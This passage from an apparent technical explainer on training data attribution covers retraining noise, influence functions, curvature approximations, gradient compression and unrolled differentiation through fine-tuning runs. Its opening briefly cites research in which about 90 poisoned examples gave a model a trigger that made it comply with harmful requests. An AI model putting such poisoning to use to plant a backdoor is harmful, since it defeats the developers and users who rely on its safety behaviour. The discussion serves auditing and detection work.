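Retraining on random halves of the data can reveal the effect of a pair of copies, since both are missing a quarter of the time, but not the effect of a large group of interchangeable examples. A random half leaves out all ten examples in a group about once in a thousand times, and all fifty practically never. Souly and colleagues used poisoned examples to make GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and 90 were enough. If a dataset contained 250 of these examples, a random half would keep about 125. The backdoor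 would therefore work after nearly every retraining, leaving almost no change in behavior for the LDS to measure.

Removing a chosen group avoids this difficulty. For each of ten queries, Li, Le and colleagues deleted the 128 highest-scoring passages from their Wikipedia dataset of 232,585 passages. They retrained with three seeds and measured the query's perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token). Perplexity rose by 0.87 with LoRIF's scores and by 0.90 with LoGRA's, a difference well within the uncertainty. Deleting the top 1% raised it by 2.9 and 2.8, respectively. Larger deletions also shorten training, which could account for part of the increase, but 128 passages are too few for that to matter.

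### How noise lowers the score

Retraining twice on the same subset gives two different outputs, so the LDS compares a method's predictions with a target that is itself partly random. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, worked out how much this costs. Let $F(S)$ be the expected output after training on subset $S$, and let its variance across subsets be $\sigma_F^2$. A single run gives $F(S)$ plus noise with variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. Averaging $R$ independent seeds gives a measured output $\bar f_R(S)$ with variance

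$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar f_R) = \sigma_F^2 + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{R}$$

The noise has nothing to do with the method's predictions $G(S)$, so it leaves their covariance with the output unchanged. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, and only one of those has grown. With $\lambda = \sigma_\varepsilon^2/\sigma_F^2$ as the ratio of noise to signal, the observed correlation is therefore

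$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(G,F)}{\sigma_G\,\sqrt{\sigma_F^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2/R}} = \frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

Vary and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ from 300 or 400 random halves of each of three datasets, with 20 or 40 seeds per half. They trained an image classifier from scratch on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned two language models, BERT on QNLI (judging whether a sentence answers a question) and GPT-2 small on WikiText-2. The last three columns, calculated from the formula, give the share of the true correlation that remains.

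| Dataset | $\lambda$ | One seed | Five seeds | Twenty seeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 48% | 77% | 92% |
| QNLI | 0.19 | 92% | 98% | over 99% |
| WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 85% | 96% | 99% |

On CIFAR-10, a perfect method would score only 0.48 with one seed per subset. It would lose much less on the two fine-tuned models, perhaps because all their runs start from the same pretrained parameters, although the tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure. For a given query, the noise lowers every method's expected score by the same factor, so scores can be compared fairly within one experiment, but not between papers that used different numbers of seeds.

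The derivation holds for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, but the LDS uses a rank correlation. Vary and colleagues convert one into the other by assuming that predictions and outputs follow a joint normal distribution. Across 220 combinations of dataset, method and number of runs, the two correlations differed by at most about 0.02, and the conversion explained nearly all of the difference.

A tester can also correct for the loss by subtracting $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$ from the measured variance, which leaves an estimate of $\sigma_F^2$. Two seeds per subset are enough to estimate $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ from the differences between runs on the same data. With this correction, Vary and colleagues reproduced the usual five-seed scores with two to five times fewer retrainings. They also found a bias from using few subsets. On CIFAR-10, correcting this bias made the score from 32 subsets as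 accurate as the score from 96 subsets without the correction.

### Why removing one example is noisier

The values of $\lambda$ in the table apply to random halves, and a rough calculation suggests how much worse single removals are. Suppose that each of $n$ examples adds a fixed amount to the output, and that these amounts have a variance of $u$ across the dataset. A random half includes or omits every example at once, and the output then varies between halves with a variance of about $nu/4$. If the tester removes one example at a time, the output varies only with a variance of $u$. The noise of a training run is about the same in both experiments, so

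$$\lambda_{\text{single}} \approx \frac{n}{4}\,\lambda_{\text{half}}$$

With the 4,656 training passages in the WikiText-2 experiment, a $\lambda$ of 0.39 becomes about 450. The measured correlation would then be about 5% of the true one with a single seed, and only about 31% with fifty. Paired seeds improve on this, possibly by a lot, but an example probably matters less in the full dataset than in half of it, which would weaken the signal further.

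Influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining. Several researchers had found that these estimates did not match the results of leave-one-out retraining in neural networks. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". Removing one example from a large dataset shifts the distribution of trained models too slightly to detect in a handful of runs, however good the estimate is. In their own experiments with small networks, common attribution methods approximated the distribution of leave-one-out results well.

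By this argument, a good method can get a low correlation, but a bad method would get one too, and only more runs can tell them apart. The experiment by Li, Le and colleagues, with fifty paired seeds, is better evidence for language models. They did not correct their correlations of about 0.4 for the noise left after averaging, so the true agreement is probably somewhat higher.

### Examples that change the spread

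An average over seeds can also hide an effect. Suppose a fine-tuned assistant gives harmful answers to 20% of test questions whatever the seed. When the developer removes one example and retrains, half of the seeds produce a model that gives no harmful answers, and the other half produce one that gives them to 40% of the questions. The average is still 20%, so the example's average effect is zero, but the developer now has an even chance of releasing a model that gives harmful answers twice as often.

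Mlodozeniec and colleagues define influence as any difference between the distribution of outcomes with an example and the distribution without it. This can be a difference in mean, as in the LDS, a difference in variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the outcomes of one distribution would have to move to match the other. When they fitted small networks to points on a curve, the most influential point depended on the measure. Removing one point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing its neighbour shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they also found images whose removal barely changed the mean of a network's output but made the output more consistent, which they confirmed by retraining.

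Their method starts from an ensemble of models trained on the full data. It shifts each model's output by the estimated effect of the removal and treats the results as a sample of outputs from retrained models. This avoids retraining for every example, but the ensemble has to be large enough to estimate the spread. The three Greek fine-tuning runs had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that the true standard deviation could be between 2.3 and 27.7.

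## How do influence functions estimate removal without retraining?

Li, Le and colleagues needed 2,550 training runs to measure the effect of removing 50 passages. An influence function estimates such effects from a single trained model. It treats an example's weight in the training loss as continuous, calculates how fast the trained parameters change with that weight, and extrapolates to a weight of zero, which is equivalent to removing the example. Statisticians developed the technique in the 1970s for regressions on small datasets. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning.

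### The derivation

Let $R(\theta)$ be the average loss over the $n$ training examples and $\hat\theta$ the parameters that minimise it. Now give example $i$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$:

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta\; R(\theta) + \epsilon\,\ell(z_i;\theta)$$

The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every $\epsilon$

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\,\nabla \ell(z_i;\hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0$$

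Differentiate this equation with respect to $\epsilon$ and then set $\epsilon$ to zero. The first term becomes the Hessian $H$ (the matrix of second derivatives of $R$, which describes its curvature) times the rate at which the parameters move. The second term leaves the example's gradient:

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla \ell(z_i;\hat\theta) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla \ell(z_i;\hat\theta)$$

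Each example has a weight of $1/n$ in the average, so removing one means setting $\epsilon = -1/n$. This gives the estimated change in the parameters, and its product with the query's gradient gives the estimated change in the measurement $\phi$:

$$\hat\theta_{-i} - \hat\theta \approx \frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla \ell(z_i;\hat\theta), \qquad \tau_i = \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\phi(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z_i;\hat\theta)$$

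The score $\tau_i$ has the same sign as the leave-one-out effect $\Delta_i$, so when $\phi$ is a loss, a positive score means the example supports the answer. Koh and Liang's formula has a minus sign and no $1/n$ because it describes adding weight to an example.

The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training data. At the minimum, the gradients of all the examples sum to zero. When one example is removed, the parameters move until the remaining gradients sum to zero again, and they move furthest in directions where the loss on the other examples has little curvature. If the curvature is 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, the same gradient moves the parameters 100 times as far in the second.

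### A calculation by hand

Fitting a single parameter $\theta$ to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 with the loss $\frac{1}{2}(x-\theta)^2$ gives their average, 4. Removing the 10 lowers the average to 2, so the true change in $\theta$ is −2.

The second derivative of this loss is 1 for every number, so $H = 1$. The gradient for the 10 is $\theta - x = 4 - 10 = -6$, and the estimated change is therefore $\frac{1}{4} \times (-6) = -1.5$. The estimate is too small because $H$ still includes the resistance of the 10 itself. With $m$ as the average of $n$ numbers, the exact change on removing $x$ and its estimate are

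$$\frac{m-x}{n-1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{m-x}{n}$$

The estimate is smaller than the true change by a fraction $1/n$, which is 25% for four numbers, 1% for a hundred and less than 0.02% for 5,900. The absolute error also grows with the distance between $x$ and the average, so it is largest when $x$ is an extreme example in a small dataset.

Now let $\phi$ be the loss on a test point at 2. Removal reduces this loss from $\frac{1}{2}(2-4)^2 = 2$ to 0, a change of −2. The gradient of $\phi$ at $\theta = 4$ is 2, so the influence score is $2 \times (-1.5) = -3$. That would make the loss −1, but a squared loss can't be negative. The score is too large this time because the formula assumes the slope of the test loss stays constant, while the real loss flattens out as $\theta$ approaches 2. Evaluating the test loss at the estimated parameter of 2.5 gives a change of −1.875, which is much closer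 to the true change of −2.

Removing several examples makes the error larger. Without the 3 and the 10, the average falls to 1.5, a change of −2.5. The separate estimates, +0.25 and −1.5, add up to −1.25, half the true change. In general, when $k$ of $n$ numbers are removed, the estimate is smaller than the true change by a fraction $k/n$. This error does not affect the linear datamodeling score (LDS), because it shrinks the estimates for all groups of the same size by the same fraction.

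When a model has more parameters, the error can be large even if the dataset is large. In ordinary linear regression, the estimate falls short of the true effect of removal by a fraction called the example's leverage, which measures how strongly the fit at that example depends on the example itself. The leverages add up to the number of parameters, so across $n$ examples they average $1/n$ with one parameter, but 0.5 with half as many parameters as examples.

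### Where language models break the assumptions

The derivation requires parameters that minimise the training loss, an invertible Hessian, and a change in weight small enough for a linear approximation. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters meets the first two conditions exactly. Koh and Liang trained such a model on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. They then removed the 500 images with the largest influence scores for one test image, one at a time, and retrained the model after each removal. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes.

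Fine-tuned language models do not meet these conditions. A single-pass run like the one by Paulo and colleagues stops well before it reaches a minimum. The Hessian may also have no inverse. In LoRA, for instance, doubling the matrix $B$ and halving $A$ leaves their product unchanged, so the loss is completely flat along that path. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that the plain formula is then undefined, because at such parameters the Hessian has zero or negative eigenvalues. (An eigenvalue is the curvature along one of the matrix's own directions.)

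The usual remedy has two parts. The Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ replaces the Hessian. It keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the model's outputs and drops the curvature of the outputs as functions of the parameters. With the usual language model loss, it has no negative eigenvalues. Damping then adds a small positive number $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue:

$$\tau_i = \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\phi(\theta^s)^\top (G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z_i;\theta^s)$$

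where $\theta^s$ is wherever training happened to stop. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a direction with a curvature of 1 gets a factor of 0.99 instead of 1, but one with a curvature of 0.0001 gets 99 instead of 10,000. Damping therefore mostly suppresses movement in flat directions. A short training run has a similar effect, since gradient descent makes little progress along flat directions in a few steps.

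Koh and Liang showed that a damped version of influence functions can work on a small network that has not converged. Their image classifier had 2,616 parameters, and its Hessian had negative eigenvalues. For the 100 most influential images, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86. They measured the actual change by removing an image and training the already trained network for another 30,000 steps, rather than retraining it from the start.

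### What the damped formula estimates

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out which counterfactual the damped formula does describe. They called it the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. For the removal of example $i$ it is

$$\arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} D_j(\theta,\theta^s) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\,\ell(z_i;\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

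The term $D_j$ measures how far the model's predictions on training example $j$ differ from those of the finished model. For a language model, it is zero when the token probabilities are unchanged and grows as they diverge. The middle term rewards a higher loss on the removed example, and the last one penalises distance from the finished parameters. The PBRF thus describes a finished model that becomes slightly worse at one example while its other predictions change as little as possible, whereas retraining produces a model that never saw the example.

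Bae and colleagues traced the mismatch between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining to five sources. First, retraining starts from the initial parameters, while the formula describes a change around the final ones. Second, damping keeps the parameters near where they were. Third, further training of an unconverged model improves its fit to all the examples, regardless of the removal. These three accounted for most of the mismatch on every task where the assumptions failed. The straight-line extrapolation and the approximate matrix inverse contributed much less, although the extrapolation error rose sharply when more examples were removed.

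They then trained five networks on handwritten digits and removed 20 random examples, one at a time. The table gives the rank correlation between the influence estimates and three versions of the true effect on test loss.

| Network | Retraining from the start | Further training of the finished model | PBRF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
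| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 removals, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.23, and training noise would have further lowered the correlations in the first column. The zeros therefore do not prove that influence functions fail to predict retraining. The high correlations in the last column are harder to attribute to noise, and they show that the formula estimates the PBRF reasonably well.

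Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF serves many of the same purposes as retraining, such as finding mislabelled examples. It is a weaker substitute for an auditor who wants to know how a model came to behave as it does, because the formula uses only the final parameters, and an example that steered early training may have a small gradient by the end. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) likewise expect influence functions to miss large reorganisations of a model's internal workings during training.

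### Approximating the inverse

The curvature matrix of a model with $p$ parameters has $p^2$ entries. Even for a LoRA adapter with four million trainable parameters, that is 16 trillion entries, or 64 terabytes at four bytes each. All practical methods therefore avoid constructing the full matrix.

Computing the vector $s = (G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla\phi$ first reduces computation, because $s$ depends on the query but not on the training example. Each score is then the dot product of $s$ with a training gradient. A program can also multiply $G$ by a vector without forming $G$, which takes about as much computation as a gradient.

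LiSSA, the method that Koh and Liang preferred for large datasets, finds $s$ from such products alone. It rests on the geometric series $1/a = 1 + (1-a) + (1-a)^2 + \dots$, which also works for suitably scaled matrices. Starting from the query's gradient, each iteration applies

$$s_{k+1} = s_k - \alpha\,(\tilde G_k+\lambda I)\,s_k + \alpha\,\nabla\phi$$

where $\tilde G_k$ is the curvature on a small random batch and $\alpha$ is a step size. The series converges quickly in steep directions and slowly in flat ones. For $a = 0.5$, a hundred terms give the correct answer of 2 to many decimal places, but for $a = 0.001$ they give 95 instead of 1,000. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, show that stopping after $J$ iterations is roughly equivalent to adding $1/(\alpha J)$ to the damping. A user who stops early is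 therefore applying more damping than the chosen $\lambda$ suggests.

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) avoids the long iteration by assuming a simple structure. It treats each layer separately. For one token, the gradient of a layer's weights is the product of the layer's input activations $a$ and the gradient $g$ at its output. EK-FAC treats these two as statistically independent, which splits the layer's curvature into two small matrices:

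$$\mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top \otimes gg^\top\big] \approx \mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\big] \otimes \mathbb{E}\big[gg^\top\big]$$

Here $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. For a layer in GPT-2 small with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, the full curvature matrix would have 5.6 trillion entries, while the two factor matrices together have about 10 million. The eigenvalue correction keeps the directions from these factors but remeasures the curvature along each one. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong and Mlodozeniec, 2025) found that omitting this correction caused most of the error in the scores in a controlled classification task.

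Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC on pretrained language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Its estimates were about as accurate as LiSSA's, and computing the inverse took orders of magnitude less time. But they measured accuracy against the PBRF and did not test how well the PBRF matches retraining. They also left out the attention layers and could search only part of the pretraining data.

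*DataInf* (2023) takes a different shortcut, aimed at LoRA. It builds each layer's curvature from the training gradients $g_j$ and swaps the order of averaging and inverting:

$$\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_j g_jg_j^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \big(g_jg_j^\top+\lambda I\big)^{-1} = \frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_j\Big(I - \frac{g_jg_j^\top}{\lambda+\lVert g_j\rVert^2}\Big)$$

The last expression needs no iteration and no large matrix, but the swap can be badly wrong if $\lambda$ is small. Suppose a model has one parameter and two examples with squared gradients of 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 1$, the correct inverse is 0.67 and DataInf's is 0.75. With $\lambda = 0.1$, they are 1.67 and 5.45.

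### Leaving the curvature out

The simplest approximation replaces the curvature matrix with the identity, so the score is the dot product of the two gradients. This is also, up to a constant factor, the effect of one more small training step on the example. The calculation takes little compute, but it ignores the effects of the other examples. When Koh and Liang dropped the Hessian from a classifier that separated ones from sevens, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared to help, even though many of them were harmful.

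LESS, which Xia and colleagues introduced in 2024 to select instruction data, adapts the gradient dot product to fine-tuning with Adam. It replaces the training example's gradient with the update that Adam would make from it. It also scales both vectors to unit length, because short responses tend to have larger gradients and would otherwise dominate the ranking. It then adds up the scores from several checkpoints of a LoRA run, weighting each score by the learning rate at its checkpoint.

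How much the curvature matters in practice seems to depend on how well a method computes it. Li, Le and colleagues scored the same compressed gradients of GPT-2 small with and without a curvature matrix and got an LDS of 0.31 and 0.06, respectively. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found almost no difference between LiSSA and the plain dot product in most of their tests on LoRA-tuned models with 7 billion parameters, where both were usually poor at finding the relevant examples. This may be because LiSSA had barely moved from its starting point, the query's gradient, where its scores equal those of the dot product. Strong damping would produce the same result.

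Li, Zhao and colleagues attribute poor influence estimates to errors in the inverse, uncertain convergence and the weak connection between changes in a model's parameters and changes in its behaviour. The last objection applies mainly to the choice of $\phi$, because the query's gradient already converts a change in parameters into a change in whatever $\phi$ measures.

### What a better inverse gains

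Wang and colleagues tested how much of the error comes from the inverse. Their method, ASTRA, starts from the EK-FAC solution and improves it with LiSSA-style iterations. It rescales each step with the EK-FAC matrix so that flat directions converge almost as fast as steep ones. ASTRA took 200 to 300 iterations per query, while LiSSA can need thousands.

The experiments compared ASTRA with EK-FAC on small regression tasks, image classifiers and GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2. Measuring the true effects for GPT-2 alone required fine-tuning 1,000 models. ASTRA had a higher LDS than EK-FAC in almost every setting, typically around 0.5 from a single model and often 0.6 when scores were averaged over models trained with different seeds. The gain was largest for a convolutional image classifier, where EK-FAC needs further simplifying assumptions. With averaging, the LDS there rose from 0.25 for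 EK-FAC to 0.6 for ASTRA.

In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues kept only the steep directions of the solution, and the LDS dropped substantially, which suggests that much of the gain came from the flat directions. Damping suppresses these directions and LiSSA reaches them last, so a heavily damped or unfinished calculation can discard much of the useful information. On one image dataset, however, the better inverse helped much more after averaging over seeds, which suggests that randomness in a single training run was the main limit there.

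### Storing the gradients

Even with a perfect inverse, finding the most influential example requires the gradient of every training example. At two bytes per number, one full gradient of a model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 gigabytes, so storing the gradients of a million examples takes 14 petabytes. Using a LoRA adapter with four million parameters reduces this to 8 terabytes. The alternative to storing the gradients is to recompute them all for each new batch of queries, as EK-FAC normally does.

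TRAK, which Park and colleagues published in 2023, shortens each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix, which roughly preserves dot products. For two gradients of unit length and a projection to $k$ numbers, the typical error in the dot product is about $1/\sqrt{k}$, or 0.016 for $k = 4{,}096$. That error is small enough to recognise two similar gradients, but it hides small differences between thousands of nearly unrelated ones.

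The random matrix can itself be too large. Compressing the gradient of a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs to 1,024 numbers would take a single matrix with 17 billion entries. Because a layer's gradient is also a matrix, LoGRA, from Choe and colleagues in 2024, compresses its two sides separately. It uses two projections from 4,096 to 32, which have only 262,144 entries between them and reduce the gradient to a 32-by-32 matrix, also 1,024 numbers. The program can apply these projections to the activations and output gradients before multiplying them together, so it never has to form the full gradient.

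LoRIF compresses this table further. It approximates the table by the product of one column and one row, $uv^\top$, and stores only $u$ and $v$. A 32 by 32 table then takes $32 + 32 = 64$ numbers per layer instead of 1,024. On OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the product kept only 31% to 39% of the table's squared size, depending on the type of layer. But Li, Le and colleagues found that, for a given amount of storage, a coarse copy of a large table gives better scores than an exact copy of a small one.

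A larger table normally needs a larger curvature matrix, $D \times D$ for a table with $D$ entries. LoRIF keeps separate curvature values only for the $r$ directions in which the training gradients vary most and treats the curvature in all the others as equal to $\lambda$. The flat directions still contribute to the score, whereas Wang and colleagues removed them in their experiment.

Li, Le and colleagues compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using their full Wikipedia dataset and 487 queries. They trained these models from scratch, so the scores may not apply to fine-tuned models.

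| Method | LDS | Storage | Time for all queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EK-FAC | 0.39 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoRIF, 32 columns and rows per table | 0.34 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
| LoGRA, large table | 0.31 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| LoGRA, smaller table | 0.21 | 144 GiB | 56 seconds |
| LoRIF, one column and row per table | 0.21 | 17 GiB | 26 seconds |
| Dot product, large table | 0.06 | 575 GiB | 210 seconds |

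EK-FAC was the most accurate method, but its 20-hour computation must be repeated for every new batch of queries. It is probably the better choice for a single investigation of a small fine-tuning set. Compression is worthwhile when many queries share one large dataset. On the 2.2 million fine-tuning examples of OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF reduced LoGRA's storage from 1,639 to 81 GiB and the time for 1,000 queries from 782 to 36 seconds, with slightly lower quality. Both methods first needed about 68 hours on one GPU to compute the gradients. Retraining was infeasible at that size, so quality here means how much one extra training step on the top examples raised the probability of the query.

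The methods differ in what they keep between queries, in the assumptions they add to the damped formula and in their main costs:

| Method | Stores | Further assumptions | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full inverse | $p^2$ numbers | None | About $p^3$ operations; feasible only for tiny models |
| LiSSA | One vector per query | Enough iterations to converge | Up to thousands of iterations per query, then all training gradients |
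| EK-FAC | Two small matrices and a set of eigenvalues per layer | Layers do not interact; activations and output gradients are independent | All training gradients for each batch of queries |
| ASTRA | The same as EK-FAC | Enough iterations to converge | EK-FAC's cost plus a few hundred iterations per query |
| DataInf | Memory in proportion to the parameters of one layer | Averaging and inverting can change places | Time in proportion to examples times trainable parameters |
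| Dot product | Nothing, or the gradients | Curvature is the same in every direction | All training gradients |
| LESS | Compressed LoRA gradients from several checkpoints | Effects of separate Adam steps add up | All training gradients at each checkpoint |
| TRAK | $k$ numbers per example | Random projection preserves the relevant dot products | One pass for the gradients, plus a large projection |
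| LoGRA | $d_1 d_2$ numbers per example and layer | The same as TRAK; layers do not interact | One pass for the gradients, then reading the store for each batch of queries |
| LoRIF | $d_1 + d_2$ numbers per example and layer, or a small multiple | The same as LoGRA; a few columns and rows describe each table, and a few directions the curvature | The same as LoGRA, with less to read |

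## What is gained by differentiating through the whole fine-tuning run?

Unrolling differentiates back through the steps that training actually took, so it can account for when training used an example and doesn't require training to have ended at a minimum. An influence function uses only the finished model. It assumes that training ended at a minimum, and it scores an example the same way whether training used it at the first step or the last.

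### How later steps carry a change forward

Suppose that plain gradient descent uses example $i$ once, at step $k$. Leaving it out shifts the parameters after that step by $\eta_k g_i$, where $g_i$ is the example's gradient at the time. The next batch then starts from slightly different parameters. Its gradient differs by its Hessian times the shift, so the step turns a shift of $d$ into $(I-\eta H)d$. By the end of training, the shift is approximately

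$$(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{k+1}H_{k+1})\,\eta_k\, g_i$$

The product of this shift and the query's gradient estimates the leave-one-out effect, so when $\phi$ is a loss, a positive score again means the example supports the answer.

The factors determine how much of the example's effect survives. With a learning rate of 0.05 and a curvature of 10, each later step halves the shift, leaving less than a millionth of it after 20 steps. With a curvature of 0.1, 90% is left after the same 20 steps. If the curvature is negative, the shift grows with each step.

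A one-parameter model with the loss $\frac{1}{2}(x-\theta)^2$ shows how differentiating through the whole run differs from using an influence function. The model starts at $\theta = 0$ and trains once on each of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, with a learning rate of 0.1. The table gives the change in the final $\theta$ when training skips the 10.

| Position of the 10 | Final $\theta$ | True change | Unrolling | Influence function |
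| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1.29 | −0.73 | −0.73 | −2.18 |
| Last | 1.50 | −0.94 | −0.94 | −2.12 |

The influence function overestimates the change because the run stopped far from the minimum, and it predicts a small effect of training order in the wrong direction. Unrolling is exact here only because the curvature is constant. In a neural network the curvature depends on the parameters, so the formula is a linear approximation.

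### From TracIn to SOURCE

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced TracIn, which follows the training run but leaves out the later steps' factors. It adds up how much the query's loss fell at each step that used the example, or approximately

$$\sum_{t:\, i \in B_t} \eta_t\, \nabla\phi(\theta_t)\cdot\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta_t)$$

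A practical version computes the gradients at a few saved checkpoints instead of at every step. LESS, the method for selecting instruction data, adapts this sum to the Adam optimizer.

TracIn holds the training set fixed and follows the model over time, whereas most other methods estimate what would have happened with a different training set (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*). The two approaches can give different results. In the run that starts with the 10, the first step lowers the loss on a test point at 2 from 2 to 0.5, a TracIn score of 1.5. Skipping the 10 raises the final loss by only 0.78, because the later steps make up part of the difference. TracIn doesn't account for this compensation. Pruthi and colleagues regard that as an advantage when the data contain near-copies, since each copy gets credit for the steps it took part in, but it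 is a disadvantage for predicting the effect of deleting examples.

The main test of TracIn was finding wrong labels. With 10% of an image dataset deliberately mislabelled, the top fifth of TracIn's ranking contained over 80% of the errors, while the top fifth of the ranking from influence functions contained under half. However, both methods used only the network's last layer, and finding odd examples is different from predicting the effect of removing them.

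Keeping the later factors is expensive if the program stores every intermediate state. According to Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, the largest model that anyone had unrolled exactly had 300,000 parameters. Their own method, SOURCE, divides the run into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. In a direction with curvature $\sigma$, a segment of $K$ steps then multiplies the example's average gradient by

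$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}$$

where an influence function would use $1/\sigma$. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, the two agree for a curvature of 1. For a curvature of 0.001, SOURCE's factor is about 10 instead of 1,000, because 100 steps are too few to move far in such a flat direction. Damping of $1/(\eta K)$, here 0.1, gives nearly the same result, so the damping that users of influence functions usually choose by hand corresponds to a length of training.

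Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints, so SOURCE took about six times as much compute as EK-FAC. Its advantage was largest for models that had trained for only a few passes or on two datasets in sequence. SOURCE can give each stage of training its own segment, whereas an influence function can't separate the stages, so SOURCE is useful for studying how an early fine-tuning stage affected a model that later went through another.

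### MAGIC's backward recursion

MAGIC keeps every step. Ilyas and Engstrom compute the exact derivative of the measurement with respect to every example's weight, for one run with a fixed seed. Let $s_t$ be the complete state at step $t$, including Adam's running averages, and let $h_t$ be the update that produces $s_{t+1}$ from $s_t$ and the example weights $w$. The computation starts at the end with $q_T = \nabla\phi(s_T)$ and works backwards:

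$$\beta_t = \nabla_w\big[h_t(s_t,w)^\top q_{t+1}\big], \qquad q_t = \nabla_s\big[h_t(s_t,w)^\top q_{t+1}\big]$$

The vector $q_t$ describes how the final measurement would respond to a small change in the state at step $t$. The program reloads that state and its batch, records in $\beta_t$ how the batch's examples could have changed the measurement through this step, and then moves $q$ one step further back. With plain gradient descent, an example in the batch gets $-\eta_t\, q_{t+1}^\top \nabla\ell(z_i;\theta_t)$, and $q_t = (I-\eta_tH_t)\,q_{t+1}$, which are the same factors as before in reverse order. The sum $\beta = \sum_t \beta_t$ gives the prediction

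$$f(w) \approx f(\mathbf{1}) + \beta^\top(w-\mathbf{1})$$

so the estimated effect of removing example $i$ is $-\beta_i$. Working backwards makes the method affordable, because a single vector $q$ serves all the training examples at once. A forward computation would have to carry a separate shift for each of them.

Differentiating through a run requires its training states in reverse order. For a LoRA adapter with four million parameters, one state takes about 48 megabytes, so all 369 steps of a run like the one by Paulo and colleagues would fit in 18 gigabytes. For full fine-tuning of a model with 7 billion parameters, storing the states for the same number of steps would take about 31 terabytes. MAGIC avoids this by storing a number of states that grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps and recomputing the rest. *Bergson*, an open-source attribution library (Quirke, Jaburi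 and colleagues, 2026), offers an alternative that stores more states and recomputes less.

One query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. That is far less than 5,900 leave-one-out runs, but the total rises with every further query, while the total for TRAK and EK-FAC stays roughly constant. The auditor also needs the original data order and settings, or has to train the model again. Developers of most open-weight models publish only the final parameters, so auditors of those models can use unrolling only on fine-tuning they control.

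The derivative is also useful only if training is smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the effect. Ilyas and Engstrom note that many standard training routines are not smooth, but that a few hundred steps of ordinary training before the attributed part are often enough to fix this. Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model, so it usually has this benefit already. Adam adds another problem because it divides by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, and the derivative of a square root is infinite at zero. This happens with LoRA at the first step, because $B$ starts at zero, which makes the gradient for $A$ zero. Adding a small constant inside the square root solves the problem but slightly changes the training run.

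### How well MAGIC predicts retraining

Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B with LoRA on a mixture of three instruction datasets and measured its loss on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They then retrained it many times with the same seed, each time leaving out a different random 1% of the examples. MAGIC's predictions had a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.97 and were also close to the measured losses in absolute size. TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. MAGIC became less accurate as the researchers removed more data, up to 20%, because a straight-line prediction gets worse further from the original dataset.

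Quirke and colleagues repeated the comparison on GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, with 50 queries and 400 retrained models. They added TrackStar, the gradient-based method that Chang and colleagues used to trace facts.

| Method | What it uses | LDS |
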